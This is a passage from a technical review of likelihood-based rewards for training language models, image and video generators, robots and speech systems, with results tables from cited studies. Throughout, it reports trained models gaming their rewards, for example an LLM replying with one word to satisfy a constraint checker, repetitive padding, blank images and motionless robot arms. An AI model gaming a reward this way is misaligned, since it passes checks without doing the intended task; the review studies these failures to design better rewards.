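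*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. "Top" means the model always chose its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it drew each token at random according to the token probabilities.

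| Reward | Llama, top | Llama, sampled | Qwen, top | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong check | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

Every likelihood reward did slightly better than the check when the model chose its most likely token at each step, but the log-probability reward did much worse when tokens were sampled. This reward heavily penalizes a model for assigning the correct answer a probability near zero, so the model learns to spread some probability over several plausible answers. The correct answer can still be the most likely one, but sampling will more often pick another.

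One benefit of this spreading is that the models trained on log-probabilities were rarely confident and wrong. For Llama, their perplexity on the reference answers (roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token) was 2.2, compared with 7.1 for models trained with the probability reward and 13.9 for those trained with the check.

Piao and Park (2026) found similar results in *GeneralThinker* with another log-likelihood reward. Training with it gave an average score of 31.5% on mathematics and science questions, the same as training with a right-or-wrong reward. On general knowledge tests, it gave a score of 36.4%, against 34.6% for the right-or-wrong reward.

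The difference between probability and log-probability rewards is clearer on long answers. A 200-token proof whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1.29 has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², which is too small a reward to learn from. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama on proofs, the probability reward left its average log-probability at −1.29, while the log-probability reward raised it to −1.11.

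However, ordinary training to imitate the proofs, without reasoning, also reached −1.11. The log-probability reward had almost eliminated the reasoning, which shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. Before training, shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability of the reference answer, so the first updates favoured shortening it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues preserved the reasoning with a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning, but the results got worse. They mention an earlier study in which a related reward beat imitation on long answers after about ten times as much training.

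This loss of reasoning isn't a clear case of reward hacking, because the models did become better at predicting the proofs. Still, it shows that a policy may raise a likelihood in a way its designers didn't intend, even when it can't alter the scored text.

### The probability of the model's own words

When there is no reference answer, a model can score its own output. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat such rewards as a separate group and warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. A reference answer is independent evidence because the policy can't change it. A policy that scores its own words chooses both the output and, in effect, how easy that output is to predict.

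Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, turned to a likelihood reward while trying to fix another reward. They trained language models on requests with added constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checked whether the response met the constraint, but not whether it answered the request. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, a model trained only on this check replied with the single word "config".

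Bayes' rule suggests what is missing. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The check stands in for the first term on the right, but the reward omits the second, the likelihood of the response given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token under a frozen copy of the original model. Responses got the bonus only if they met at least one constraint.

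The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check and likelihood band | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Band without a floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
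| Band without a ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

With the likelihood bonus, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical token probability rose from 0.22 to 0.51. But quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and responses became more than three times as long. Most of the extra length was repetition, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 71% to 18%.

The check alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, so the bonus caused at most part of the decline. The bonus was meant to restore quality but didn't, and it made the failed responses long and repetitive instead of short and improbable. The test used one small model, and likelihood was only part of the reward.

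The bonus had this effect even though it was small. At the average values in the table, repetition raised it from about 0.02 to 0.05, while the check could contribute up to 1. A likely reason is that GRPO compares eight responses to the same request. If all eight do equally well on the check, they differ only in the bonus, and the rescaling turns that difference into a full-sized advantage. A small weight on a likelihood reward therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

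### A band with a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, rewards likelihoods within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The frozen model then scores both answers given the request alone. The answer written under constraints usually gets the lower score, ℓ₀, which becomes the floor, and the free answer's score, ℓ₁, becomes the ceiling. During training, a response with average log-likelihood ℓ gets

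- the check's reward alone if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the check's reward plus 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, provided it meets at least one constraint
- nothing if ℓ is above ℓ₁

A model earns no extra reward by moving from the middle of the band to the top, and it loses all of it by going over. The last two rows of the table show that both limits matter. Responses became short and improbable again without the floor. Removing the ceiling made them longer and more predictable, and quality fell to 3.51.

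Across five model settings, training on the check alone raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. With the band, the figures were 34.6% and 4.59, so the band protected quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraints met. A stronger KL penalty did worse in the one model where Yoon and colleagues tried it. When the penalty was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the model met only 23.0% of constraints.

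The band works because the original model can already answer the request well without constraints. Its likelihoods show what a normal answer looks like, so the method is good at preserving quality but has no obvious way to raise it much. Like the typicality tests described earlier, it could also accept text that is partly repetitive and partly improbable, because the average could fall inside the band. That didn't happen in this experiment, where 70% of the two-token sequences in the responses were distinct.

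### Why summed likelihoods favour silence

The repetition depends on averaging the log-likelihood over tokens. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a negative log-likelihood of 40 nats the first time it appears. If each further copy adds only 2 nats because the model assigns high probability to further repetition, ten copies total 58 nats over 200 tokens. The average log-likelihood rises from −2 to −0.29 nats per token, though the copies add no content.

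The total log-likelihood penalises this repetition, because every additional token makes it more negative. Multiplying the averages in the table by the lengths gives about −730 nats for the original responses and −1,140 for the repetitive ones, so the repetition would have lowered the total even though it raised the average.

Summing also has a flaw, which machine translation researchers knew about years earlier. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed a search that is guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

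If a good translation has 30 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. If the model gives even a 1 in 10,000 chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more likely. The problem gets worse with longer sentences, and the empty translation was the most likely output for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

The model nonetheless translated well in normal use, because the usual search explores only a few promising continuations and misses the empty output. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, it scored 30.3 with that search but 2.1 with the exact search. Optimising the same likelihood more effectively therefore made the translations almost worthless. Requiring a minimum length helped only a little, because many outputs were then just above the minimum.

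Dividing the log-likelihood by the length fixed this. On a subset of sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search went from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, close to the ordinary search's 37.0. But the same averaging favoured repetition in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the translation search considered only outputs up to about 1.2 times the length of the source sentence, too short for hundreds of repeated words, while a model trained with reinforcement learning could generate up to 2,048 tokens.

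An image generator usually produces the same number of values for every picture, so the sum and the average of their log-likelihoods rank its pictures identically. The generator can't raise the likelihood by stopping early or going on longer. The closest equivalents are leaving parts of the picture blank and repeating the same texture across it.

### A generator that scores its own pictures

SOLACE, Kim and Cho's method and the first example in this account, adds noise to a picture the generator has made. The reward is the negative logarithm of the generator's squared error in recovering that noise. All 16 pictures for a prompt get the same eight noise samples, so no picture benefits from easier noise. Four of the samples are the negatives of the other four, so the average of all eight is exactly zero.

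The generator predicts the velocity v, the direction from the picture's compressed code z₀ toward the noise ε, rather than the noise itself. Adding z₀ to v gives an estimate of the noise. The true velocity is ε − z₀, so the error in this estimate equals the error in the predicted velocity, which the generator was originally trained to minimise on real pictures. SOLACE therefore measures how well the generator would have done on its own picture if that picture had been in its training data.

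At 512 by 512 pixels, training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score for composition from 0.65 to 0.71, matching the much larger version of the model. Accuracy at writing requested text rose from 0.61 to 0.67. In a user study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, the trained model did better than the original on realism and agreement with the prompt. Scores from preference models barely changed, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that the reward doesn't align strongly with human preference.

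Better lettering fits the theory. A letter can be garbled in many ways, so each garbled form is improbable, like the misspelled words in the earlier example. Better composition may have a similar cause if merged or half-formed objects are harder to predict than complete ones. The prompt probably contributes little, since Lee and colleagues found that removing it hardly changes the score.

Results were less favourable at a higher resolution, although the gains in composition and lettering remained. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the original model scored 5.98 for aesthetics and 1.15 on ImageReward, while a version trained at that resolution scored 5.38 and 0.93. Kim and Cho present this as a trade-off between measures. The drop might reflect a loss of fine detail, which matters more in large pictures, but they didn't measure detail directly.

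SOLACE also repaired some of the damage from training on a preference reward, PickScore. That training had lowered the generator's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54, and further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77. PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73 but stayed above the original 22.34. When one prompt asked for a yellow bicycle and a red motorcycle, the PickScore-trained generator drew a yellow motorcycle, and SOLACE corrected the error. The token likelihood in Hong and colleagues' experiments also counteracted a different reward's failure.

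After training with SOLACE, the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B had a Dynamic Degree of 0.51, up from 0.47, and slightly higher consistency scores. This result comes directly from training with a likelihood reward, and it goes against the prediction that likelihood favours stillness. However, the test covered only part of VBench, and Dynamic Degree can't distinguish better movement from faster movement.

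### When the pictures went blank

The gains depended on settings that kept the reward from being fully exploited. Kim and Cho describe a typical collapse. The score climbed sharply and stayed high, and then the generator produced images with little or no texture. Two choices caused it:

- training on more than about 60% of the denoising steps
- generating the pictures without classifier-free guidance

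The noise in plain images is easy to find because the generator can guess the clean picture and subtract it from the mixture. For the bell-curve images used earlier, the best possible squared error in SOLACE's noise estimate is

s² / ((1 − t)²s² + t²)

for each value in the picture, where s is the standard deviation of that value across pictures and t is the share of noise in the mixture. With equal parts picture and noise (t = 0.5), reducing s from 1 to 0.1 lowers the error from 2 to 0.04 and raises the reward by 3.9. Uniform pictures with hardly any variation are therefore a very effective way to increase the score.

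The successful version trained only on the last 60% of the steps. Early steps determine the broad layout, so leaving them out of training makes it harder for the policy to learn to empty the whole picture. This is consistent with Karczewski and colleagues' search for likely images, which produced blank results when it took over early. Training on late steps still changes the policy's behaviour on early ones, because the same network handles all the steps. For FLUX.1-dev, Kim and Cho trained on only the last half of the steps to make training more stable.

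Guidance helps during sampling because, according to Kim and Cho, sampling without it reduces exploration and inflates the scores. Guidance also keeps the prompt's content prominent in every picture in the group, so blank pictures would be rarer and training would have fewer chances to reinforce them. The scoring step doesn't use guidance, and adding it there lowered text accuracy from 0.67 to 0.59.

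A KL penalty alone did not prevent the collapse. Comparing more pictures per prompt didn't help either, because groups of 32 made training unstable. In the successful runs, pictures stayed varied. Kim and Cho used CLIP features to measure how much 64 pictures for the same prompt differed, and the score went from 0.952 to 0.955. That measure could miss a gradual loss of texture, but it would probably detect a set of nearly identical pictures.

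Kim and Cho support their choice of reward by comparing three ways to generate images. The average score was 0.31 for 10 steps without guidance, 0.52 for 10 steps with guidance and 0.98 for 20 steps with guidance, and visual quality rose in the same order. This shows that the score can separate poor pictures from good ones, although blank images also score very well. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the score can rank pictures made with the same settings, which GRPO needs, or about where the ranking fails.

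### A frozen or an updated scorer

In SOLACE, the generator scores its own images, so the scorer changes during training. The alternative, scoring with a frozen copy of the original generator, has a different ideal solution.

Let q be the policy and p the original model. With a frozen scorer, as shown earlier, the average reward is highest when every picture is the mode of p. If the scorer is the policy itself and the score is an exact log-likelihood, the average reward is

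E_q[log q(x)] = −H(q)

This is the negative of the entropy, so training simply reduces variety. Repeating any single picture would be optimal, whether or not it is plain. Adding a KL penalty of weight β relative to p gives

(1 − β) E_q[log q(x)] + β E_q[log p(x)]

If β is less than 1, the best policy still produces only one picture, and the penalty's only effect is to make that picture the mode of p. If β is greater than 1, the best policy is proportional to p^(β/(β−1)). With a frozen scorer, however, the best policy is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which keeps some variety for every positive β.

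Kim and Cho set β to 0.04, but the threshold of 1 doesn't apply directly because their score isn't an exact log-likelihood and GRPO rescales it. The calculation still helps explain why a KL penalty might fail to prevent a collapse when the scorer is updated too.

In practice the updated scorer did better, reaching 0.71 on GenEval and 0.67 on lettering, against 0.69 and 0.61 for the frozen one. With the frozen scorer, lettering was no better than before training, and ImageReward fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82. Kim and Cho suggest that the generator scores images more reliably as it improves. Alternatively, an updated scorer may simply move the policy further in the same number of steps, which would help while training is still improving pictures and hurt afterwards. Comparing the two policies at an equal distance from the original model would help separate these explanations.

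Kim and Cho also note that the frozen scorer caused no severe over-optimisation. But freezing the scorer doesn't always prevent over-optimisation. The scorer in Yoon and colleagues' experiment was also frozen, and the model still learned to repeat itself.

### Score distillation for 3D objects

Kim and Cho took the idea of using a generator as a critic from score distillation, an older way to create 3D objects from text. Large collections of captioned 3D models were scarce, but image generators had been trained on enormous numbers of pictures. In *DreamFusion* (2022), Ben Poole, Ajay Jain and colleagues therefore used an image generator to evaluate a 3D object by how it looks from different directions.

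The object starts out almost shapeless. At each step, the program picks a random camera position, renders a picture x of the object, and adds noise ε to it. A frozen image generator then predicts the noise from the noisy picture x_t and the prompt c. The program adjusts the object's parameters θ using the average of

w(t) × (predicted noise − ε) × ∂x/∂θ

where w(t) weights the noise levels and the last factor says how each pixel depends on the object. The generator's parameters never change, and there is no policy that learns to make new objects. Each object requires its own optimisation of thousands of steps.

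Score distillation minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences between the distribution of noisy copies of a picture and the generator's distribution of noisy images. The noise added to a single picture has a fixed spread, so the entropy term of each divergence is constant and only the average log-likelihood of the noisy copies can change. The method therefore maximises output likelihood, smoothed over noise levels, with no reward for variety.

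The bell curve shows where this leads. If the values in real pictures have mean μ and standard deviation s, the difference between predicted and added noise averages

t(1 − t)(x − μ) / ((1 − t)²s² + t²)

At every noise level, this is zero only when x = μ. The picture moves straight to the mode, whereas ordinary sampling from the same generator would produce typical, varied pictures. DreamFusion's results had two faults consistent with the theory of likelihood maximisation. Its objects tended to have smooth surfaces with little fine detail, and different random starts gave similar objects for the same prompt.

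Oversaturated colours were another common fault, and guidance explains much of it. DreamFusion needed very strong guidance (w = 100) to produce coherent objects, while Kim and Cho's setting for ordinary pictures corresponds to w = 6. In an invented example, colour saturation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all images, and a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.8 across images that fit the prompt. At low noise levels, the guided optimum is then 0.5 without guidance (w = 0), 1.6 at w = 6 and 2.4 at w = 100. The last value is more than two standard deviations above the average for images that fit the prompt. Theory predicts this kind of exaggeration for conditional likelihood.

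Zhengyi Wang, Cheng Lu and colleagues addressed both problems in *ProlificDreamer* (2023). They replaced the added noise ε in the update with the prediction of a second network, which they trained continually on renderings of the current objects. For bell curves, the two networks' predictions match only when the renderings have the same mean and spread as the generator's images. The replacement in effect restores the missing entropy term, so the target is the generator's whole distribution instead of its mode. The method worked with ordinary guidance strengths and produced more detailed and varied objects with more natural colours. This is good evidence that the objective, rather than the image generator, caused much of the smoothness and saturation.

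### Objects with several faces

Many early results had misplaced or repeated features, such as a dog with a face on each side of its head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. It wasn't due to maximising likelihood as such.

The scorer evaluates one rendering at a time. Most photographs captioned "a dog" show the dog's face, so a view of the back of the head is less probable for that caption. Suppose that view scores 10 nats lower than a view with a face, and the dog is rendered from four directions. A dog with four faces then avoids the 10-nat penalty that a normal dog gets in several of the views. Each picture of the four-faced dog looks fine on its own, and the scorer can't check whether all four could show the same animal. Even a perfect model of single photographs would have this weakness.

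ProlificDreamer's change doesn't remove this cause, because it still compares individual renderings with individual images. DreamFusion partly addressed the problem by adding words such as "front view" or "back view" to the prompt to match the camera angle. This lowers the score of a face that appears in a view from behind, if the generator responds correctly to the phrase. Training captions rarely mention the direction of view, so the generator often follows these words only loosely.

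A more complete fix is to score several views together. *MVDream* (2023), by Yichun Shi, Peng Wang and colleagues, trained an image generator to produce four views of the same object at known camera positions. For two views, the joint log-likelihood is

log p(x₁, x₂ | c) = log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | x₁, c)

If the first view shows the dog's face, the second term makes another face on the opposite side very improbable. Scoring the views separately replaces that term with log p(x₂ | c), which ignores the first view. Video scorers that average over frames have a similar problem. MVDream greatly reduced the number of objects with extra faces while still using score distillation, so in this case scoring the whole object mattered more than changing the objective. Training MVDream required renderings of 3D models, the kind of data that DreamFusion was designed to do without.

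## Likelihood rewards in robot control, speech and protein design

Predictions about likelihood rewards come mostly from experience with images and video, so other kinds of output are a fairer test of them. Researchers have used likelihoods to train robots and speech generators and to choose protein sequences. Several of the predicted failures appeared, including robot arms that hardly moved and speech that became flat or slow. But researchers also trained capable robots with a likelihood reward, which experience with image generators gave little reason to expect.

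### Robots trained on expert videos

Escontrela and colleagues, whose coin example illustrated the theory, wanted to train robots and game-playing agents without writing a reward for each task. Their 2023 method, VIPER, starts by training a video model on recordings of experts. The model then stays fixed while a new agent practises, and after every action the agent receives

r = ln p(next frame | previous frames) + β × exploration bonus

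The first term of the reward is the likelihood of the agent's own video under the video model. The model compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame into a grid of codes and predicts the codes one at a time. The second term is an exploration bonus, used in place of the entropy term in the theory. One version of the bonus is larger for an action when the predictions of several learned models about its result differ more.

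The VIPER experiments covered 28 tasks: 15 in simulated movement, 7 Atari games and 6 with a simulated robot arm. For the movement and Atari tasks, the video model learned from the best episodes of expert agents trained on the true reward. A motion-planning program with full information about the scene supplied 100 demonstrations of each arm task.

VIPER came close to expert performance on the movement tasks, although its agents received only pixels and never the true reward. In the Atari games it approached agents trained on the game's own reward. On the arm tasks it did better than agents trained on the true reward, which gives little guidance because it arrives only after a long series of correct actions. The video model's likelihoods also worked as a reward for training one type of arm to handle a saucepan, although the training videos showed only another type of arm doing so.

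The training videos probably explain much of this success. They showed only skilled behaviour, so a probable video was usually a good one, whereas a model of web images learns from both good and bad pictures. A robot also has less freedom than an image generator because it can change what the camera sees only by moving. It generally can't produce a blank frame, however probable that frame would be.

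### Stationary arms and an unfamiliar scoreboard

A robot can still keep its surroundings predictable by doing nothing. On the arm tasks, the video model gave high likelihoods to videos of a stationary arm, and agents trained with those likelihoods as rewards rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the high frame rate was partly responsible. The arms in the demonstrations start slowly, so neighbouring frames are almost identical and predicting no change is nearly right.

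To fix this, they used only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward. An arm that accelerates steadily from rest travels 16 times as far in four frames as in one, so a motionless arm becomes much easier to tell from an expert's.

This is the motion collapse of video generators under a real output likelihood. It is one of the clearer confirmations of the theory because it appeared even though every demonstration showed an arm carrying out a task. Training only on good examples therefore doesn't remove the problem.

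Without the exploration bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed, and results improved as the bonus's weight, β, rose to 1. This fits the theory only loosely, because the bonus isn't an exact entropy term. When Escontrela and colleagues replaced the likelihood with the error of a model that makes a single prediction of the future, agents often settled into a stationary pose. The researchers also warn that an agent may seek out situations where the video model is least uncertain, even when these are bad for the task.

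In the game Pong, the experts never lost a point, so the opponent's score was always zero in the training videos. When the opponent scored against a learning agent, the screen showed a digit that had never appeared in that position in those videos, and the agent's play became erratic. Covering the scoreboard when training the video model made play more stable.

A fixed penalty for the unfamiliar digit wouldn't change which move earns the most, so the harm probably came from worse predictions of the ball and paddles. Either way, the reward became unreliable just after a mistake, when a learner most needs it. Compression can instead remove details that matter. Codes that are too coarse can leave out the ball in the game Breakout, and a reward computed from them then can't depend on where the ball is.

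### Rewarding a predictable future

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diffusion Reward* that a video model's log-likelihood is the wrong quantity to use as a reward. VIPER's reward dropped sharply on expert videos from outside its training set, even though the behaviour was just as good. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to VIPER's video model. On recordings of a real robot hand, a diffusion model's predictions had a similarity of 0.856 to the true frames, against 0.768 for VIPER's type of model. In simulation the two were nearly equal.

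Their replacement asks how varied the possible futures are. The diffusion model takes the last two frames, generates a next frame of its own and estimates the log-probability of that generated frame. Averaged over many such predictions, this gives

−H = E[log p(next frame | previous frames)]

which is high when the model expects only one thing to happen. The reasoning is that the model has seen expert situations before, so its predictions there agree with each other. In their measurements, futures generated from expert videos had an average similarity of 0.941, compared with 0.829 for videos of random actions.

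If the weighted coin has a 60% chance of heads, a log-likelihood reward gives −0.51 for heads and −0.92 for tails, so it always favours heads. The new reward gives −0.67 for either side. It therefore no longer favours the single most probable outcome, but it still favours predictable situations, such as a robot standing still.

Huang and colleagues don't report stationary arms, but their full reward also includes a novelty bonus and a reward for completing the task, both of which discourage standing still. In nine of the ten tasks, the novelty bonus had a weight of 0.95 and the predictability term 0.05, though the two are on different scales. On two difficult robot-hand tasks, reducing the novelty bonus too far made results much worse.

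With this combination, success rates were 38% higher than with the best alternative on seven gripper tasks and 35% higher on three hand tasks. VIPER, with the same task reward added, did worse than the novelty bonus alone. Rescaling VIPER's log-likelihoods helped, which suggests that it did worse partly because they varied so much in size and drowned out the bonus.

Another comparison tested both rewards with both kinds of video model, and the new reward did better than log-likelihood with each. This supports the argument against log-likelihood, although the comparison covers two tasks with three runs each. It is less clear that measuring varied futures caused the improvement. When Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from the generated predictions, performance fell to about the level of the log-likelihood reward, so some of the benefit may have come from noise in the reward that encouraged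 exploration.

Diffusion models have since become common in robot learning. *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 169 papers and found a notable rise in the use of these models for planning and for representing the robot's surroundings, as well as for rewards.

### The likelihood of an instruction

FoMo, the method of Lubana and colleagues, instead uses a language model's likelihood of the instruction given the video as the reward. They did not train a robot on this reward, but tested whether it drops when something is wrong with the video. The videos came from seven simulated tabletop tasks, with about 4,300 test videos for each.

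The table gives the average log-likelihood of the correct instruction for two of the tasks. In the rows marked "successes only", the network that connects the video to the language model learned only from videos of successful attempts. In the other rows, it also learned to make the instruction improbable for reversed videos and for videos that repeat a single frame.

| Task and training | Correct video | Reversed | One frame repeated | Unrelated video |
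|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, successes only | −0.80 | −1.18 | −1.14 | −37.49 |
| Sorting, with failures | −1.52 | −77.28 | −44.30 | −49.51 |
| Rotating, successes only | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.12 | −34.83 |
| Rotating, with failures | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −33.98 |

With successes only, the sorting instruction had a typical probability of 45% after the correct video and 32% after one repeated frame. A single frame shows which objects are on the table, which determines most of the instruction's wording, so a video without motion can score well under a conditional likelihood too. The repeated frame came from a random point in the video and sometimes showed a finished task, so a robot that never moved might score lower.

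Training with failures fixed this for sorting, but the test used the same two alterations as the training. After that training, a reversed video scored far below a completely unrelated one, which would be unlikely if the score were a true likelihood of the instruction. The score behaves more like the output of a detector trained to reject certain failures, so the improvement is weak evidence for likelihood itself as a reward. On the rotation task, the score did not separate a correct video from a frozen one, with or without failure training.

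The reward was better at checking objects. For the correct sorting video, changing the colours named in the instruction lowered its log-likelihood from −0.81 to −4.17, even with successes only.

### Clearer speech

Conditional likelihood is more likely to work as a reward for speech than for images. An image of the written caption is a failure, but a text-to-speech system should produce speech in which every word of the text is recognisable. The theory still predicts that speech maximising the likelihood of its text will be exaggerated, so it should be easier to transcribe than ordinary speech but may sound less natural.

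Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, trained two speech generators on 4,000 sentences. The generator spoke each sentence eight times, and the speech recogniser Whisper supplied two measurements of each recording. One was the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters in the transcript relative to the length of the text. The other was the negative log-likelihood of the correct text given the audio, NLL = −log p(text | audio). They turned these into scores between 0 and 1,

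1 − tanh(3 × error rate) and exp(−NLL / 3)

and combined them with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Most recordings had no transcription errors at all, so the error rate couldn't rank them, but the likelihood could. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) rewards a likelihood of the same type, computed from the speech tokens before they become sound.

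The table shows error rates in percent for one of the generators, CosyVoice2.

| Speech | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.33 | 2.10 | 8.53 | 7.43 |
| Before training | 1.41 | 2.46 | 12.45 | 8.58 |
| Error-rate reward | 1.34 | 2.43 | 10.05 | 6.37 |
| Likelihood reward | 0.98 | 2.36 | 9.36 | 6.59 |
| Both | 1.07 | 2.30 | 9.09 | 6.16 |

In Chinese and Korean, the trained generator's speech was easier to transcribe than recordings of people, as the theory predicts. Whisper itself transcribed the Korean speech, so that result could partly reflect Whisper's quirks, but a different recogniser transcribed the Chinese.

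Listeners didn't object to this much exaggeration. Ten native speakers of each language rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and the English average rose from 4.22 to 4.31 with the likelihood reward alone and to 4.43 with the combined reward. The combined reward improved ratings significantly in all four languages. The second generator, Llasa-1B, made far fewer errors after training but sounded no more natural.

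### Monotone speech

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), Shin, Ahn and colleagues got a very different result from almost the same formula. Prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech. They started from Llasa-1B, trained it further on 36,000 hours of Korean and then on 18 hours of one speaker's customer calls, and applied a reward that combined the error rate with an NLL term. Training used 1.6 million text prompts. In the listening test, 27 people cast 596 votes between pairs of recordings, which Shin and colleagues used to compute Elo ratings, as in chess rankings.

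| Version | Error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Error rate and NLL | 2.20% | 754 |
| The same, plus similarity to the speaker's voice | 42.63% | 879 |
| Trained on human choices, second round | 3.60% | 1190 |

Transcription improved, but the pitch range narrowed and listeners heard the speech as monotone. The trained version rated 396 Elo points below the original, so it would win only about 9% of comparisons between the two. Adding voice similarity to the reward made the results worse, because the generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence. Training on 200 human choices per round worked better, but its best rating was only 40 points above the original, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons.

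It isn't clear which kind of likelihood this reward used. The method description defines the NLL per generated token, which suggests an output likelihood of the speech. The conclusion uses the term "Whisper-NLL", which suggests a conditional likelihood, the recogniser's likelihood of the text, as in Liu and colleagues' work. Either kind could lead to flat speech. A steady pitch is easy to predict, so an output likelihood rewards it directly. A transcript contains the words without the melody, so a conditional likelihood doesn't reward expressive pitch and may penalise it when it makes a word harder to recognise.

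The amount of training could explain the different outcomes. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 sentences and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, while Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts and mention no penalty. If the amount of training is the reason, the first study stopped while clearer speech was still an improvement. The studies also differ in their starting models and voices, so only a run that tracked listeners' ratings throughout training could settle the question. *EmphTTS* (2026) addresses the flattening by adding a reward for correctly placed emphasis.

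### Slow speech, silence and padding

A speaker can also make words easier to recognise by slowing down. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, found an extreme case when they trained with an error-rate reward and no KL penalty. The average output more than doubled in length within a few thousand training steps. The reward used a recogniser that transcribes speech into kana, the Japanese phonetic script, because many Japanese characters have several readings and an ordinary transcript can hide a wrong one.

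A penalty with a weight of 0.04 largely prevented this. The penalised version kept almost the original duration and misread 7.17% of the target characters' sounds, against 9.65% for a reward based on ordinary transcripts. The gain also held with a second recogniser not used in training. The more precise reward was also easier to exploit, since the ordinary transcript reward changed the length only moderately even without a penalty.

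*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) also notes that speech generators tend to speak more slowly when trained with recogniser rewards. It adds a penalty for recordings much longer or shorter than their group's median length, and a reward for varied pitch. The penalty removes the advantage of being the slowest in a group, but it can't correct a slowdown that has already happened, because the median slows down too.

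Speech editing is a clearer case of output likelihood used as a reward. In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) train a model to replace part of a recording with new words without an audible join. Their reward is the average log-likelihood of the new speech tokens under a frozen text-to-speech model, given the text and the speech before the edit. They expected this reward alone to favour silence or repetition, so they added a reward for correct words. An output gets no reward if more than 20% of its words are wrong or if its length differs from the original segment's by more than 20%.

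With these limits, listeners' ratings rose from 3.86 to 4.01 for inserted words and from 3.79 to 3.88 for deletions, and word errors fell slightly. Ren and colleagues didn't test the likelihood term alone or train without it, so the gain may come partly from the reward for correct words. The experiment does show that rewarding output likelihood caused no visible harm over 400 training steps when both the words and the length had limits.

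Learned quality scores for speech can fail more severely. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes emotional speech generators that raise a learned reward by producing acoustic artifacts. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained one generator on several scores that predict listeners' ratings. The middle column of the table gives UTMOS, a score that none of the rewards included. The last column gives Elo ratings from 30 listeners, with an uncertainty of about 100 points per rating.

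| Reward | Separate quality score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.51 | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 |
| Word errors, UTMOSv2 and Distill-MOS | 4.56 | 2125 |

With SCOREQ as the reward, the speech degenerated into padding while its score rose almost to the maximum. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 didn't help. SCOREQ had agreed with listeners on 91% of pairs in a collection of recordings with audible faults, more than any other score tested. As with the video scorers, high accuracy on existing examples didn't make it a safe reward. Asonitis and colleagues also found that one learned score, Distill-MOS, did no measurable damage on its own.

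### Protein sequences

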